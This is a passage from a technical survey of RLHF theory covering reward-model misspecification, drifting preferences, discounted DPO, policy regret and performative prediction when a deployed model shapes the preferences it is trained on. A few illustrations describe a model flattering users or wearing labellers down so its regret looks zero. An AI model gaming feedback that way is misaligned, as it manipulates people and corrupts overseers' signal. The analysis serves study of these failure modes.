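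In the cycle, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produces average win rates of 52%, 45% and 53%. C does best because it mostly meets A. Other sampling weights change the ranking, although the preferences are the same in every row (A's score is set to zero):

| How the pairs are chosen | Score of B | Score of C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gives A, B, C equally often | 0 | 0 | Tie |
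| Policy gives A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | −0.28 | 0.04 | C |
| Policy gives A 10%, B 60%, C 30% | −0.04 | −0.32 | A |
| Policy gives A 30%, B 10%, C 60% | 0.32 | 0.28 | B |
| Only A–B and B–C | −0.41 | −0.81 | A |
| Only B–C and C–A | 0.81 | 0.41 | B |

Munos and colleagues prove that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong about some pair of answers, the fitted scores always depend on how often each answer is sampled. Sampling one answer in the pair more often gives the model's error on that pair more weight in the other answer's average win rate. The old scores then no longer reproduce that average, so the fit must change.

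Collecting comparisons from different policies across rounds is harmless only under realizability, meaning that the model class contains the true preference function. Otherwise, the best approximation in the class differs from policy to policy, and a model fitted to the pooled rounds is a compromise that depends on how many comparisons came from each policy.

The same problem arises if a true reward exists but the network is too limited to represent it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this case while keeping the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, the reward model converges to the best approximation for that policy's answers. Once training has changed the policy, a different approximation would be better. The policy gradient, which the algorithm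 uses to update the language model, is then generally wrong, so training may not reach the optimal policy however much data it uses.

Their remedy is to reweight the old comparisons instead of buying new ones. A comparison between a¹ and a² receives the weight

π(a¹|x) · π(a²|x) / (π₁(a¹|x) · π₁(a²|x)),

where π₁ supplied the answers and π is the current policy. With enough data, minimizing the weighted loss gives the best approximation for the current policy's answers. The error bound is proportional to the largest weight, which can be astronomical for long answers.

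Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected reward model doesn't guarantee convergence to an optimal policy, and the cycle shows how convergence can fail. If training starts from π₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with β = 0.1, and each round fits the best Bradley-Terry scores to the current policy's answers, the next policy gives A 78% of the time. The three policies after it give, in turn, C 87%, B 97% and A 99% of the time. Each fit is already the best possible for its own data, so even unlimited labels don't stop the rotation. Pooling the data from all rounds should damp the swings, but the scores would still depend on the mixture of past policies.

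The clearest experimental support for the inconsistency argument comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, a bumpy reward and a reward network with only four hidden units. Standard training stagnated, while reweighting got close to the best policy in three stages. On a summarization task, reweighting also raised a one-billion-parameter language model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% when a larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, and from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano did both.

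Reweighting probably explains only part of these gains. In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001 to limit variance, so even a pair that becomes a billion times as likely under the new policy gets at most about 2% more weight. Their method also resets the KL reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

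### Targets that don't depend on sampling

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) avoids the reward model by making the game sequential. A leader gives an answer, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. In the cycle, the follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A. The leader chooses the answer that loses least often to its best reply, so without penalties the leader doesn't need to randomize.

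Three tries are enough to show a user every answer in the cycle, but three independent samples from the uniform Nash policy include the user's favourite only 70% of the time. In an experiment with a small language model, the follower's answers beat the leader's 60.5% of the time, according to a learned preference model.

Pásztor and colleagues point out that leaving one pair out of the dataset can change which answer a fitted reward ranks first, whereas the Nash and Stackelberg solutions don't depend on the dataset because they are defined from the true preference function. An algorithm still has to estimate that function. If labellers never compare two particular answers, a flexible preference model can assign any probability to that pair and still fit the data perfectly. With enough comparisons of every pair, the data determine the answer whatever the proportions of the comparisons, which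 is an advantage over using a false reward model. Pásztor and colleagues list the need for a well-specified and representative preference function as a limitation.

In the learning guarantees, that requirement takes the form of realizability of P\*. Ye and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all assume it, as does the regret analysis in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026). They also assume a single P\* for all rounds. Like r\*, P\* has no index for the round or the policy, so it can describe any pattern of preferences that doesn't change with either.

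Reweighting also requires labellers to judge a given pair of responses the same way under both policies. The full ratio between a record's probabilities under the two policies includes the probability of its label, which cancels only if this condition holds.

Relaxing the Bradley-Terry assumption allows preferences of any form but still requires them to stay constant. Suppose the pool contains only the three groups with circular rankings, in equal numbers, and the penalty is negligible. The equilibrium gives each answer one third of the time. If the group that ranks A first grows to 40% and the other two shrink to 30% each, the equilibrium becomes 40% A, 20% B and 40% C. The policy that the algorithm was supposed to find is then no longer the equilibrium, even though no individual has changed their mind.

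## Preferences that drift independently of the model

All the guarantees so far compare the algorithm with a single policy, which is best in every round because the distribution of preference labels never changes. If preferences drift, there may be no single policy that does well throughout. Theorists then compare the policy chosen in each round with the best policy for that round, and call the total shortfall dynamic regret.

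The cleanest results concern dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two of K options and sees which one wins. There are no prompts and no KL penalty, and comparisons between some options give no information about the others. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, let the win probabilities P_t change from round to round. If the learner compares a¹ with a² in round t, its regret against option j is

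½ · [P_t(j, a¹) + P_t(j, a²)] − ½.

The regret in each round is the average probability that a comparison option j beats the learner's two choices, minus ½, so it never exceeds ½. Static regret uses the same j in every round, while dynamic regret lets j change between rounds, usually to the current best option.

No algorithm can keep up with arbitrary change, so the bounds depend on how much preferences change. Saha and Gupta measure this in two ways:

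- S is the number of switches, meaning rounds in which the preferences differ from those of the round before. (The theorem also counts the first round, so S = 1 for constant preferences.)
- V is the total variation. For each round, take the largest change in any win probability since the round before, then add these up.

In the earlier example, labellers tired of answer B's style and went from preferring it 62% of the time to 38%. If nothing else changes, this adds 0.24 to V whether it happens overnight or steadily over a thousand rounds. The gradual change counts as a thousand switches and the overnight change as only one, so V is a better measure of slow drift than the number of switches.

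### What tracking costs

Saha and Gupta's algorithm has dynamic regret of order √(SKT) when preferences switch S times, and of order V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when their variation is V, both up to logarithmic factors.

Starting afresh after every switch would give the first bound. Learning fixed preferences over T rounds incurs regret of about √(KT), so S equal stretches incur S · √(KT/S) = √(SKT). Under gradual drift, the learner could instead restart every L rounds. It would then incur regret of about √(KL) in each of T/L blocks, plus up to about VL in total because preferences move within blocks. Choosing L to balance the relearning in short blocks against the outdated labels in long ones gives the second bound.

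With K = 10, T = one million and V = 1, the best block length is about 21,500 rounds, and the bound is also about 21,500. That is an average of 0.022 per round, so the best option would beat the learner's choices about 52% of the time. With constant preferences, the bound would be about 3,200. More drift raises it as follows, with hidden constants set to 1:

| V over a million rounds | Bound on dynamic regret | Average per round |
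|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,500 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 46,400 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 215,000 | 0.215 |
| 12,500 | 500,000 | 0.5 |

In the last row, preferences move by 1.25 percentage points per round and the bound equals the largest possible regret, so it is uninformative. Smaller steady drift is also a problem. If preferences move by 0.1 points in every round, V grows in proportion to T and the average stays at 0.215 however long the learner continues.

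Better algorithms can't fix this in general. Saha and Gupta prove lower bounds that match both rates up to logarithmic factors, using problems in which a new, randomly chosen option becomes the best after each switch. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also shows that, in multi-step decision problems, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret vanishes if total variation grows linearly with time.

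Saha and Gupta's algorithm gives each option a weight, raises the weights of winners, and adds a small share of the total weight to every option in each round. With a million rounds, that share is about three in a million, which is enough for a long-unpopular option to recover without a restart if preferences change.

The algorithm needs to know S or V in advance to get these rates. If S is unknown, the first bound rises to S · √(KT). *ANACONDA* (2022) calls this requirement impractical and criticizes both measures for counting changes that hardly matter, such as a reversal between two poor options. It aims to remove both limitations. Designing an algorithm specifically for drift may also help less under mild drift than the theory suggests. In Saha and Gupta's simulations with V = 10, an older algorithm with no guarantee on dynamic regret did nearly as well as theirs.

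For a language model, K would be the number of possible answers, which makes these bounds useless as they stand. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) replaces the K options with continuous settings, such as the weights in a mixture of reward models. Its algorithm compares two nearby settings and moves towards the winner. The dynamic regret is of order T^(3/4) · √(1 + P/D), where P is the total distance that the benchmark setting moves and D is the width of the allowed range. The algorithm doesn't need P as an input. If the benchmark crosses the whole range three times, the bound is twice what it is for a fixed benchmark, but after about a thousand crossings in a million rounds it is trivial. The theorem also requires losses to be convex in the settings, which is reasonable for a few tuning parameters but not for a neural network's weights.

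### Giving old comparisons less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to a dataset that labellers produced over a long period. Their Non-Stationary DPO assumes a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward also depends on the time t of the comparison:

P(a¹ beats a² | x, t) = σ(r(x, a¹, t) − r(x, a², t)).

The aim is a good policy for the reward at the current time T. The method multiplies the DPO loss on each comparison by a power of a discount factor ρ between 0 and 1 (γ in the paper), so the comparison's weight shrinks geometrically with age. With ρ = 0.95, the weight halves in about 14 time steps.

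Suppose labellers preferred B to A 62% of the time for 50 steps and 38% of the time for the next 50. Weighting all the comparisons equally gives an even split, as before. With a discount factor of ρ = 0.95, comparisons from the first 50 steps make up only 7% of the total weight, and the estimate is about 40%, close to the current 38%. The estimate is also noisier, because the 100 weighted steps contain about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones. Discounting is also a standard method in bandit problems with a drifting parameter, as in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026).

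For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features, up to normalization, Son and colleagues bound the loss in current reward by a term of order

d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

where n is the number of comparisons and B bounds the total distance that the true parameter travels. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of the usual four for fixed preferences. B also has to stay the same while n grows, although the theorem assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per time step, so more data means a longer history. As with dueling bandits, steady drift prevents the bound from shrinking to zero. The reference policy must cover every direction in feature space, and the developer must know B to set ρ = 1 − √(B/(dT)).

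A rough choice of ρ may be good enough. In a synthetic test with eight parameters and 100 time steps, the parameter travels a distance of about π, so the formula gives ρ ≈ 0.94. For values of ρ from 0.5 to 0.97, the trained policy favoured the currently preferred answer in more than 80% of test pairs.

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three kinds of simulated drift:

- Answers to survey questions moved gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. Non-Stationary DPO reached accuracies above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Writing the time step into the prompt barely helped.
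- One reward model labelled the early comparisons and another the later ones. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the discounted method led by as much as 20 points. When it reversed 70% or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.
- The labelling standard moved from helpfulness to safety. With a gradual change, the discounted method led by more than 10 points.

With no drift, the two methods performed equally well. The tests with drift are favourable, since each has a single large shift in one direction. In the helpfulness-to-safety experiments, Son and colleagues also set the discount factor using the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

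They leave the online version to future work, and it needs more than a discounted loss. In Xiong and colleagues' method, the enhancer's uncertainty along a direction stays low once labellers have compared enough answers along it. Under drift, the algorithm would also have to discount those past comparisons, so that uncertainty grows back and it tests old conclusions again. It would then have to keep exploring indefinitely, and regret can't stay logarithmic if preferences keep changing.

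Two systems adapt online but lack such guarantees. *PREFER* (2026) learns which aspects of a product a user wants review summaries to cover. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect to another, its estimates followed with a lag. A version that selected material partly at random recovered better, presumably because it kept showing the user aspects that had seemed unimportant. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones. Those preferences complemented one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could abandon an outdated one.

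### Drift or noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently people answer the same comparison when no model is involved. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks, with some comparisons repeated. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison changed about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

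That inconsistency alone is not evidence of drift. A person with a fixed probability of picking patient A, somewhere between 80% and 94%, would be just as inconsistent, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for this. Better evidence comes from the logistic models that Keswani and colleagues fitted to each person's separate sessions. The models' predictions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, whereas constant noise would produce the same disagreement regardless of the gap. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. But individual changes affect the distribution of labels only if they don't cancel out across the pool of labellers.

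Keswani and colleagues also ask which preferences a system should follow after preferences change. A considered change of mind seems to deserve more weight than a change due to fatigue. Dynamic regret doesn't distinguish between them, because it always measures performance against the current preferences.

### When the model causes the drift

In these theorems, the amount of drift is taken as given and doesn't depend on the model. Lu and colleagues state this explicitly by assuming an "oblivious adversary" that fixes every loss function before the learner makes its random choices. Likewise, the reward r(x, a, t) in Non-Stationary DPO depends on the date but not on which model people were using.

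Some regret bounds still hold when the environment reacts to the learner, but they are less informative. The amount of drift, V, then depends partly on training, so a developer can't know it before choosing an algorithm. An algorithm that makes larger changes to its answers may also cause more drift, which weakens its own guarantee. Low regret may not indicate success either. If a model wore labellers down until they chose at random, every option would win half the time, and dynamic regret would be zero from then on.

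*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows labels to react in a limited way. Labels come from several sources and can deviate from an ideal standard, even adaptively, and the bound depends on a budget for the total deviation. The target is still that one standard, so any influence on labellers counts as error. This is appropriate when flattery temporarily fools people, but not when what they want changes in a lasting way.

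The comparator causes a deeper problem. Regret asks how well another policy would have done with the preferences that people formed while using the learner's policy. Had the developer deployed the other policy from the start, their preferences might have been different. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to account for this. Let u_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the reward in round t, which may depend on every action so far. The two measures compare the learner with a fixed action b as follows:

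- Standard regret: Σₜ [u_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, b) − u_t(a₁, …, a_t)]
- Policy regret: Σₜ [u_t(b, …, b) − u_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

The two regret measures coincide if earlier actions don't affect later rewards. Otherwise, standard regret describes an impossible situation in which the comparator takes action b but the environment responds to the learner's past actions.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret when the environment has unlimited memory. In their proof, all later rewards depend only on the first action. If the algorithm starts with a particular action y, which it does with probability p, every later reward is 0. Otherwise, every later reward is 1. Over T rounds, the algorithm therefore loses about pT on average compared with always choosing some fixed action other than y. With ten actions, at least one has p ≥ 0.1, so an environment can always force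 an average loss of about 0.1 per round. Standard regret is zero throughout because later actions don't affect the rewards. The analogy in RLHF would be a first release that permanently destroys users' trust.

A better guarantee is possible if rewards depend only on the current action and the previous m. The algorithm can then hold each action for a block of rounds and learn only from the block's average reward, most of which reflects how people respond once they are used to the action. For K actions, this gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Iterative RLHF is similar because the developer keeps one policy for a whole batch of labels. But the argument applies only if the effects of earlier policies on people fade quickly compared with the length of a batch, so it doesn't cover lasting changes in taste.

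Minimizing standard regret can also make policy regret worse. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove that in some environments, every sequence of actions with low standard regret has linear policy regret, and vice versa. A simple variant of their example has two actions, a plain answer and a flattering one. After two plain answers in a row, another plain answer earns 0.5 and a flattering one earns 1. After any other history, both earn 0. Always answering plainly earns 0.5 per round, the best possible long-run average, but its standard regret is also 0.5 per round because flattery would have earned more at every step. Flattering whenever it would earn 1 has no standard regret, but averages only a third per round.

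The same paper shows that this conflict disappears in repeated games where both sides use stable learning algorithms with low standard regret. "Stable" means that changing a few of the opponent's recent moves would change the algorithm's behaviour only slightly on average. People who pursue fixed interests and adjust gradually might fit that description. The theorem doesn't cover people whose interests change, because it requires each player's payoffs to stay the same throughout the game.

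All these results on policy regret also assume that the learner observes rewards. Comparisons show only differences in reward, so a learner relying on them would not detect a policy that gradually made every possible answer less valuable to people by the same amount. To estimate policy regret, a developer would need a measure that can be compared across people who have used different models, such as the long-term satisfaction of separate groups of users.

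## Why the proofs fail when preferences respond to the model

Policy regret allows people to react to a model in any way, which is why so little can be proved about it. Performative prediction instead assumes that the data distribution depends only on which model is deployed, so deploying the same model again produces the same distribution. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) used this assumption to study developers who keep retraining on data that their own models have influenced. In one example, a bank charges higher interest rates to borrowers its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

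The guarantees for RLHF can hold however strongly the model influences which comparisons are chosen. But all the proofs share a step that fails when the model influences how people judge those comparisons.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ be the parameters of a model and D(θ) the distribution of data that follows its deployment. The developer doesn't know the map from θ to D(θ), but can deploy a model and sample the result. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of good model:

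- A performatively stable model minimizes the expected loss on D(θ), the data from its own deployment. Retraining on that data returns the same model.
- A performatively optimal model minimizes the performative risk, E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ). Each candidate's risk uses the data that this candidate would produce.

"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin flip. Suppose a feature X is either 1 or −1, the coin lands heads with probability ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Changing θ therefore changes both the prediction and the coin's true probability. The stable model has θ = 0.25. When X = 1, it predicts heads 75% of the time, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. When X = 1, it predicts 83% although the true probability is 77%, but its expected squared error is lower (0.183 compared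 with 0.188) because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

Repeated retraining fits each model to the data from the last one, so that θₜ₊₁ minimizes the expected loss on D(θₜ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable model under a condition on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity s.** Moving the parameters by a distance of 1 moves the data by at most s. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
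- **Smoothness M.** The gradient of the loss changes by at most M times any change in the data or the parameters.
- **Strong convexity k.** In every direction, the loss curves upward at least as much as the parabola kx²/2.

Repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge to the stable model if s < k/M. When the parameters move by 1, the data move by at most s and the gradient of the loss by at most sM. The curvature of the loss limits the shift in the best fit to sM/k. If sM/k is below 1, every refit brings the model closer to the stable one. A ratio of 0.5 reduces the distance a hundredfold in seven refits, and a ratio of 0.9 takes 44.

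Retraining can fail if any part of the condition fails. Without strong convexity, it may not converge even when feedback is very weak. For example, suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = sθ. After the developer deploys θ = 1, y is positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. After the developer deploys θ = −1, the loss is lowest at θ = 1, so the models alternate forever for any s > 0. If the response is discontinuous, there may be no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise. Then deploying any prediction leads to an outcome that a different prediction would fit better.

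### Reward models as performative predictors

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF fits this framework. The model θ is the reward model, and deploying it means training a policy against it. D(θ) is the distribution of prompts and answers that this policy produces. If a reward model is stable, the developer can optimize against it, collect new comparisons, refit and get the same reward model back, so it isn't overoptimized.

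Wolf and colleagues doubt that the convergence theorem applies to the policies they train with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The theorem requires a bound on how sensitive the data is to changes in the reward model. With PPO, a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy, so this bound generally doesn't hold.

In the idealized problem, the sensitivity is finite but can be very large. Suppose π₀ gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and let g be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The best policy, the Gibbs policy, gives A with probability σ(g/β), a function with slope 1/(4β) at g = 0. The slope is 2.5 at β = 0.1 and 2,500 at β = 0.0001, the penalty in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. With that penalty, raising g from 0 to 0.001 raises the policy's probability of A from 50% to 99.995%.

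Strong convexity also fails, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged and the loss is nearly flat where reward differences are large. Penalizing large weights would restore strong convexity, but a penalty strong enough to satisfy s < k/M might prevent the reward model from fitting the labels.

### Why the true reward is stable

The guarantees in the earlier sections don't need the condition. If labellers prefer answer a¹ in a pair with probability p, the expected loss on that pair is lowest when the reward model also assigns a¹ a win probability of p. Under the fixed label law, each pair's p is the same in every round, and under realizability, r\* matches p on every pair. So r\* minimizes the expected loss on D(θ) for every θ, including its own, and is therefore stable. However abruptly the policy changes between rounds, no choice of pairs makes another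 reward function fit better than r\*.

If each batch also covers every answer well, one refit on unlimited labels reaches r\* from any starting point (up to a constant for each prompt, which has no effect). Without good coverage, there can be false stable points. In the earlier example, π₀ gives one answer a probability of one in a million, and that answer has reward 1 while every other answer has reward 0. If a reward model scores all answers equally, the policy trained on it is π₀ again. On comparisons produced by π₀, this reward model's expected loss is within 0.0000003 of the minimum, so retraining would hardly ever correct it, even though its policy has a gap of 0.31 at β = 0.05. Exploration rules out such reward models by adding comparisons that they predict badly.

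Although r\* is stable, it need not minimize performative risk. Suppose answer A has reward 1, answer B has reward 0, π₀ gives them equally often and β = 0.1. The policy for r\* almost always answers A, so labellers mostly see two copies of A and can only guess. The expected log loss is about 0.693, the same as for a fair coin. An incorrect reward model with a reward difference of 0.15 instead of 1 produces a policy that answers B 18% of the time. Labellers then compare A with B more often, and the performative risk falls to 0.684 because those labels are easier to predict than guesses between identical answers.

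Labels are noisier when the two responses are close in quality, and good policies produce such pairs. Accuracy on new comparisons can therefore fall even when nothing is wrong, and performative risk is the wrong target for a reward model. The developer wants a policy with a high value J, and under the fixed label law, r\* leads to the policy that maximizes J.

### The step that fails

Now let people's judgements depend on the model they have been using. In round t, labellers prefer a¹ with probability σ(⟨θ\*ₜ, z⟩), where z is the difference between the answers' feature vectors and θ\*ₜ depends on the policy πₜ. Xiong and colleagues' proof controls the estimation error through the sum

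Σ [y − σ(⟨θ\*, z⟩)] z

over all past comparisons, where y is 1 if the labeller preferred a¹ and 0 otherwise. This is the gradient of the log-likelihood at θ\*. Under the fixed label law, the terms average zero and mostly cancel, so over n comparisons the sum grows only like √n.

When preferences respond, a term from round t averages

[σ(⟨θ\*ₜ, z⟩) − σ(⟨θ\*, z⟩)] z

instead of zero. These averages can all point in the same direction, in which case the sum grows in proportion to n. For example, suppose labellers prefer A to B 51.2% of the time before deployment and 63.3% afterwards. Relative to the original preferences, each later label is too high by 0.12 on average. Over 10,000 comparisons the excess adds up to about 1,200, while random noise contributes only about 50. No other choice of θ\* would make the errors average zero in every round.

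The bound on the total squared error of the estimate now has an extra term that grows with the number of comparisons. The proofs for greedy sampling and for general preferences rely on the same kind of bound, so they fail at the same step. The exploration arguments still hold because they don't involve labels.

Adding the policy to the reward function's inputs would make the conditional distribution of labels fixed again. If r(x, a, π) describes preferences under every policy, the probability of a label depends only on the prompt, the answers and π. But the learner then has to estimate how people would judge answers after using policies that nobody has deployed, and comparisons collected under one policy are evidence about preferences under another only if the developer assumes some relation between them. The objective J also changes, because it has to score each policy by the preferences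 that policy would produce.

Refitting only to the latest batch makes the errors around θ\*ₜ average zero again, but training a new policy on the result changes people's preferences once more.

### Two answers, two outcomes

Take two answers, A and B, that π₀ gives equally often. If the reward model puts A ahead by g, the policy gives A with probability σ(g/β). Suppose that after people have used this policy, their true preference gap is

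h(g) = 0.05 + c · tanh(g/(2β)).

The tanh term equals the policy's probability of A minus its probability of B. People start with a slight preference for A, and c measures how much they come to prefer whichever answer they see more often. With c = 0.5, a model that always answers A raises A's win rate in people's comparisons from 51% to 63%, and one that always answers B lowers it to 39%. These numbers are illustrative.

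The developer refits each round on unlimited new labels, so the next reward gap is h(g). With β = 0.1:

| Refits | Reward gap, starting from 0 | Reward gap, starting from −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.17 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 0.53 | −0.43 |
| 5 | 0.55 | −0.44 |

The reward gap settles near 0.55 if it starts above −0.034 and near −0.44 if it starts below. Pooling the labels from all rounds would slow the movement but eventually lead to the same two values.

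The starting point can depend on chance. Suppose the developer fits the first reward model to comparisons of A with B made before deployment. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 36% chance that sampling noise puts the estimate below −0.034. With 1,000, the chance is about 9%. Later labels would correct this early error under the fixed label law, but here it can become permanent because people come to agree with it.

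The two outcomes compare as follows:

| | Upper outcome | Lower outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 0.55 | −0.44 |
| Policy gives A | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| People prefer A to B | 63% | 39% |
| Regret by current preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Value J if B's reward is always 0 | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| Value J if A's reward is always 0 | −0.07 | 0.37 |

In both cases the reward model is exactly right and the policy is the best one for people's current preferences, so dynamic regret is zero from then on. Comparisons can't determine which outcome is better because they reveal only differences in reward, as the last two rows show. The upper outcome is better if exposure changed only how much people liked A, and the lower one is better if exposure changed only how much they liked B.

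More exploration doesn't help to choose between the outcomes, because the current preferences are already known. Showing labellers more of the rarer answer would only confirm the current gap. If users also receive exploratory answers, and these are random in more than about 37% of cases, the lower outcome disappears. But this happens because the model has less influence on people, and it doesn't help the developer learn which outcome would be better for them.

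Every starting point leads to the same outcome whenever c is below 0.2. The slope of h is at most c/(2β), which is then less than 1, so each refit brings any two starting points closer together. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the second outcome appears only when c reaches about 0.31. A stronger KL penalty has a similar effect. With c = 0.5, the slope stays below 1 for any β above 0.25. At β = 0.3, every starting point leads to a reward gap of 0.24 and a policy that gives A 69% of the time. The model still influences people's preferences, since they now prefer A 56% of the time instead of 51%, but the result no longer depends on the starting point.

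If people tire of what they see often, c is negative. With c = −0.5 and β = 0.1, the reward gap ends up alternating between about 0.54 and −0.45, because each model makes people prefer the answer it gives less often. Pooling the labels from all rounds does help in this case, damping the swings until the gap settles near 0.014. At that point, the policy gives A 54% of the time and people's preferences match the reward model.

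### What can be proved about stability

With more than a few parameters, it can be hard to find even one stable model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem becomes PPAD-hard once the ratio sM/k is slightly above 1, even with a quadratic loss and a linear response. This makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved efficiently, no variant of retraining will efficiently find a stable model in every case. This is a worst-case result, and the stable points in the two-answer example are easy to find by hand.

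Randomizing over several models avoids the difficulty. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They prove that the models from any online learning algorithm with low regret form such a mixture, however people respond. The average excess loss is at most Regret(T)/T.

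Their proof also needs errors that average zero, but it measures each error as the difference between a round's observed loss and the expected loss on that round's own distribution, D(θₜ). This difference averages zero by definition, so the response can be discontinuous or depend on the whole history of deployments. But this approach gives a weaker conclusion. For RLHF, it would be that no single reward model could have predicted the labels from all rounds better, on average, than the reward models the developer used. Both outcomes in the two-answer example meet this condition.

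The result covers log loss, which the original theorem excluded because it isn't strongly convex. With log loss, the excess loss falls like (log T)/T. For strongly convex losses, the result also covers refitting to all past data. In the example with no stable model, this refitting brings the predictions ever closer to ½. The mixture in that example is also performatively optimal in the limit, but Farina and Perdomo note that this isn't true in general.

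For a general convex loss, a mixture can need about 10,000 deployments to reach an excess loss of 0.01, ignoring constants. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same two researchers, reduces the number to about d · log(1/ε) for d parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 deployments, which would take less than a year at one a week.

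They also prove that when sM/k is at most 1, averaging the parameters of their mixture gives a single stable model. The two-answer example shows why such a condition is necessary. Choosing between the two outcomes at random gives a stable mixture, provided that people respond to the model they actually receive. But a single model with the average of the two reward gaps, 0.05, is not stable, because the next refit moves the gap to 0.18.

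The proviso matters for RLHF because a mixture makes sense if the developer can draw a model from it and see how people respond to that model. Tastes that form over months of use would instead depend on all the models people have used. In that case, the proof for history-dependent data applies only to the sequence of models the developer actually deployed.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) extends mixtures to decision problems with states, where a deployed policy can change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. If only the rewards change, stable mixtures exist, even when the change is discontinuous. If the transition probabilities change too, some problems have no stable mixture, because some other policy always has a clear advantage. The bandit problem of RLHF theory has no transitions, so stable mixtures exist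 there. A long conversation does have transitions, because each answer affects what the user asks next. Mandal's algorithm also requires observed rewards, whereas labellers supply only comparisons.

Even a stable model may perform poorly. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, analyse a model θ that predicts a single number. Deploying it shifts the number's average by aθ and increases the spread by bθ. Retraining converges when a is between −1 and 1, but the stable model's performative risk exceeds the minimum by a fraction b²/(1 − a)², because retraining accounts for the shift in the average but not for the extra spread that each model creates. With a = b = 0.5, the stable model's risk is twice the minimum.

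Kabra and Patel show that a suitable penalty on θ leads retraining to the optimal model instead. The right penalty depends on how strongly people respond, which the developer would first have to estimate. They also find that with a constant number of new samples per round, retraining never settles exactly, because every batch adds noise. Either collecting slightly more samples in each round than in the last or penalizing departures from the previous model more heavily each round fixes this.

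Collecting more human data, a common remedy for feedback loops, can't be relied on when preferences respond to the model, because fresh labels already reflect the model's influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) mentions the remedy in another setting, where fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize language models that developers repeatedly train on generated text.

### Labellers who respond differently from users

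Paid labellers and ordinary users may respond differently to a model. Labellers who read thousands of its answers might come to like its style while users grow tired of it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of mismatch between a sample and the population it comes from. In the paper's worst case, people in the sample fulfil the model's predictions while the rest of the population does the opposite.

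Rodemann and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss and bounded sensitivity in how people respond to the model. If at most m of the n people in the sample respond in each round, some terms in their bound on the excess loss shrink as n grows, but one grows with m/n. A larger sample doesn't reduce that term if the same fraction of people respond. The term also grows with the number of refits, exponentially if the response is strong enough. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing people and learning from them.

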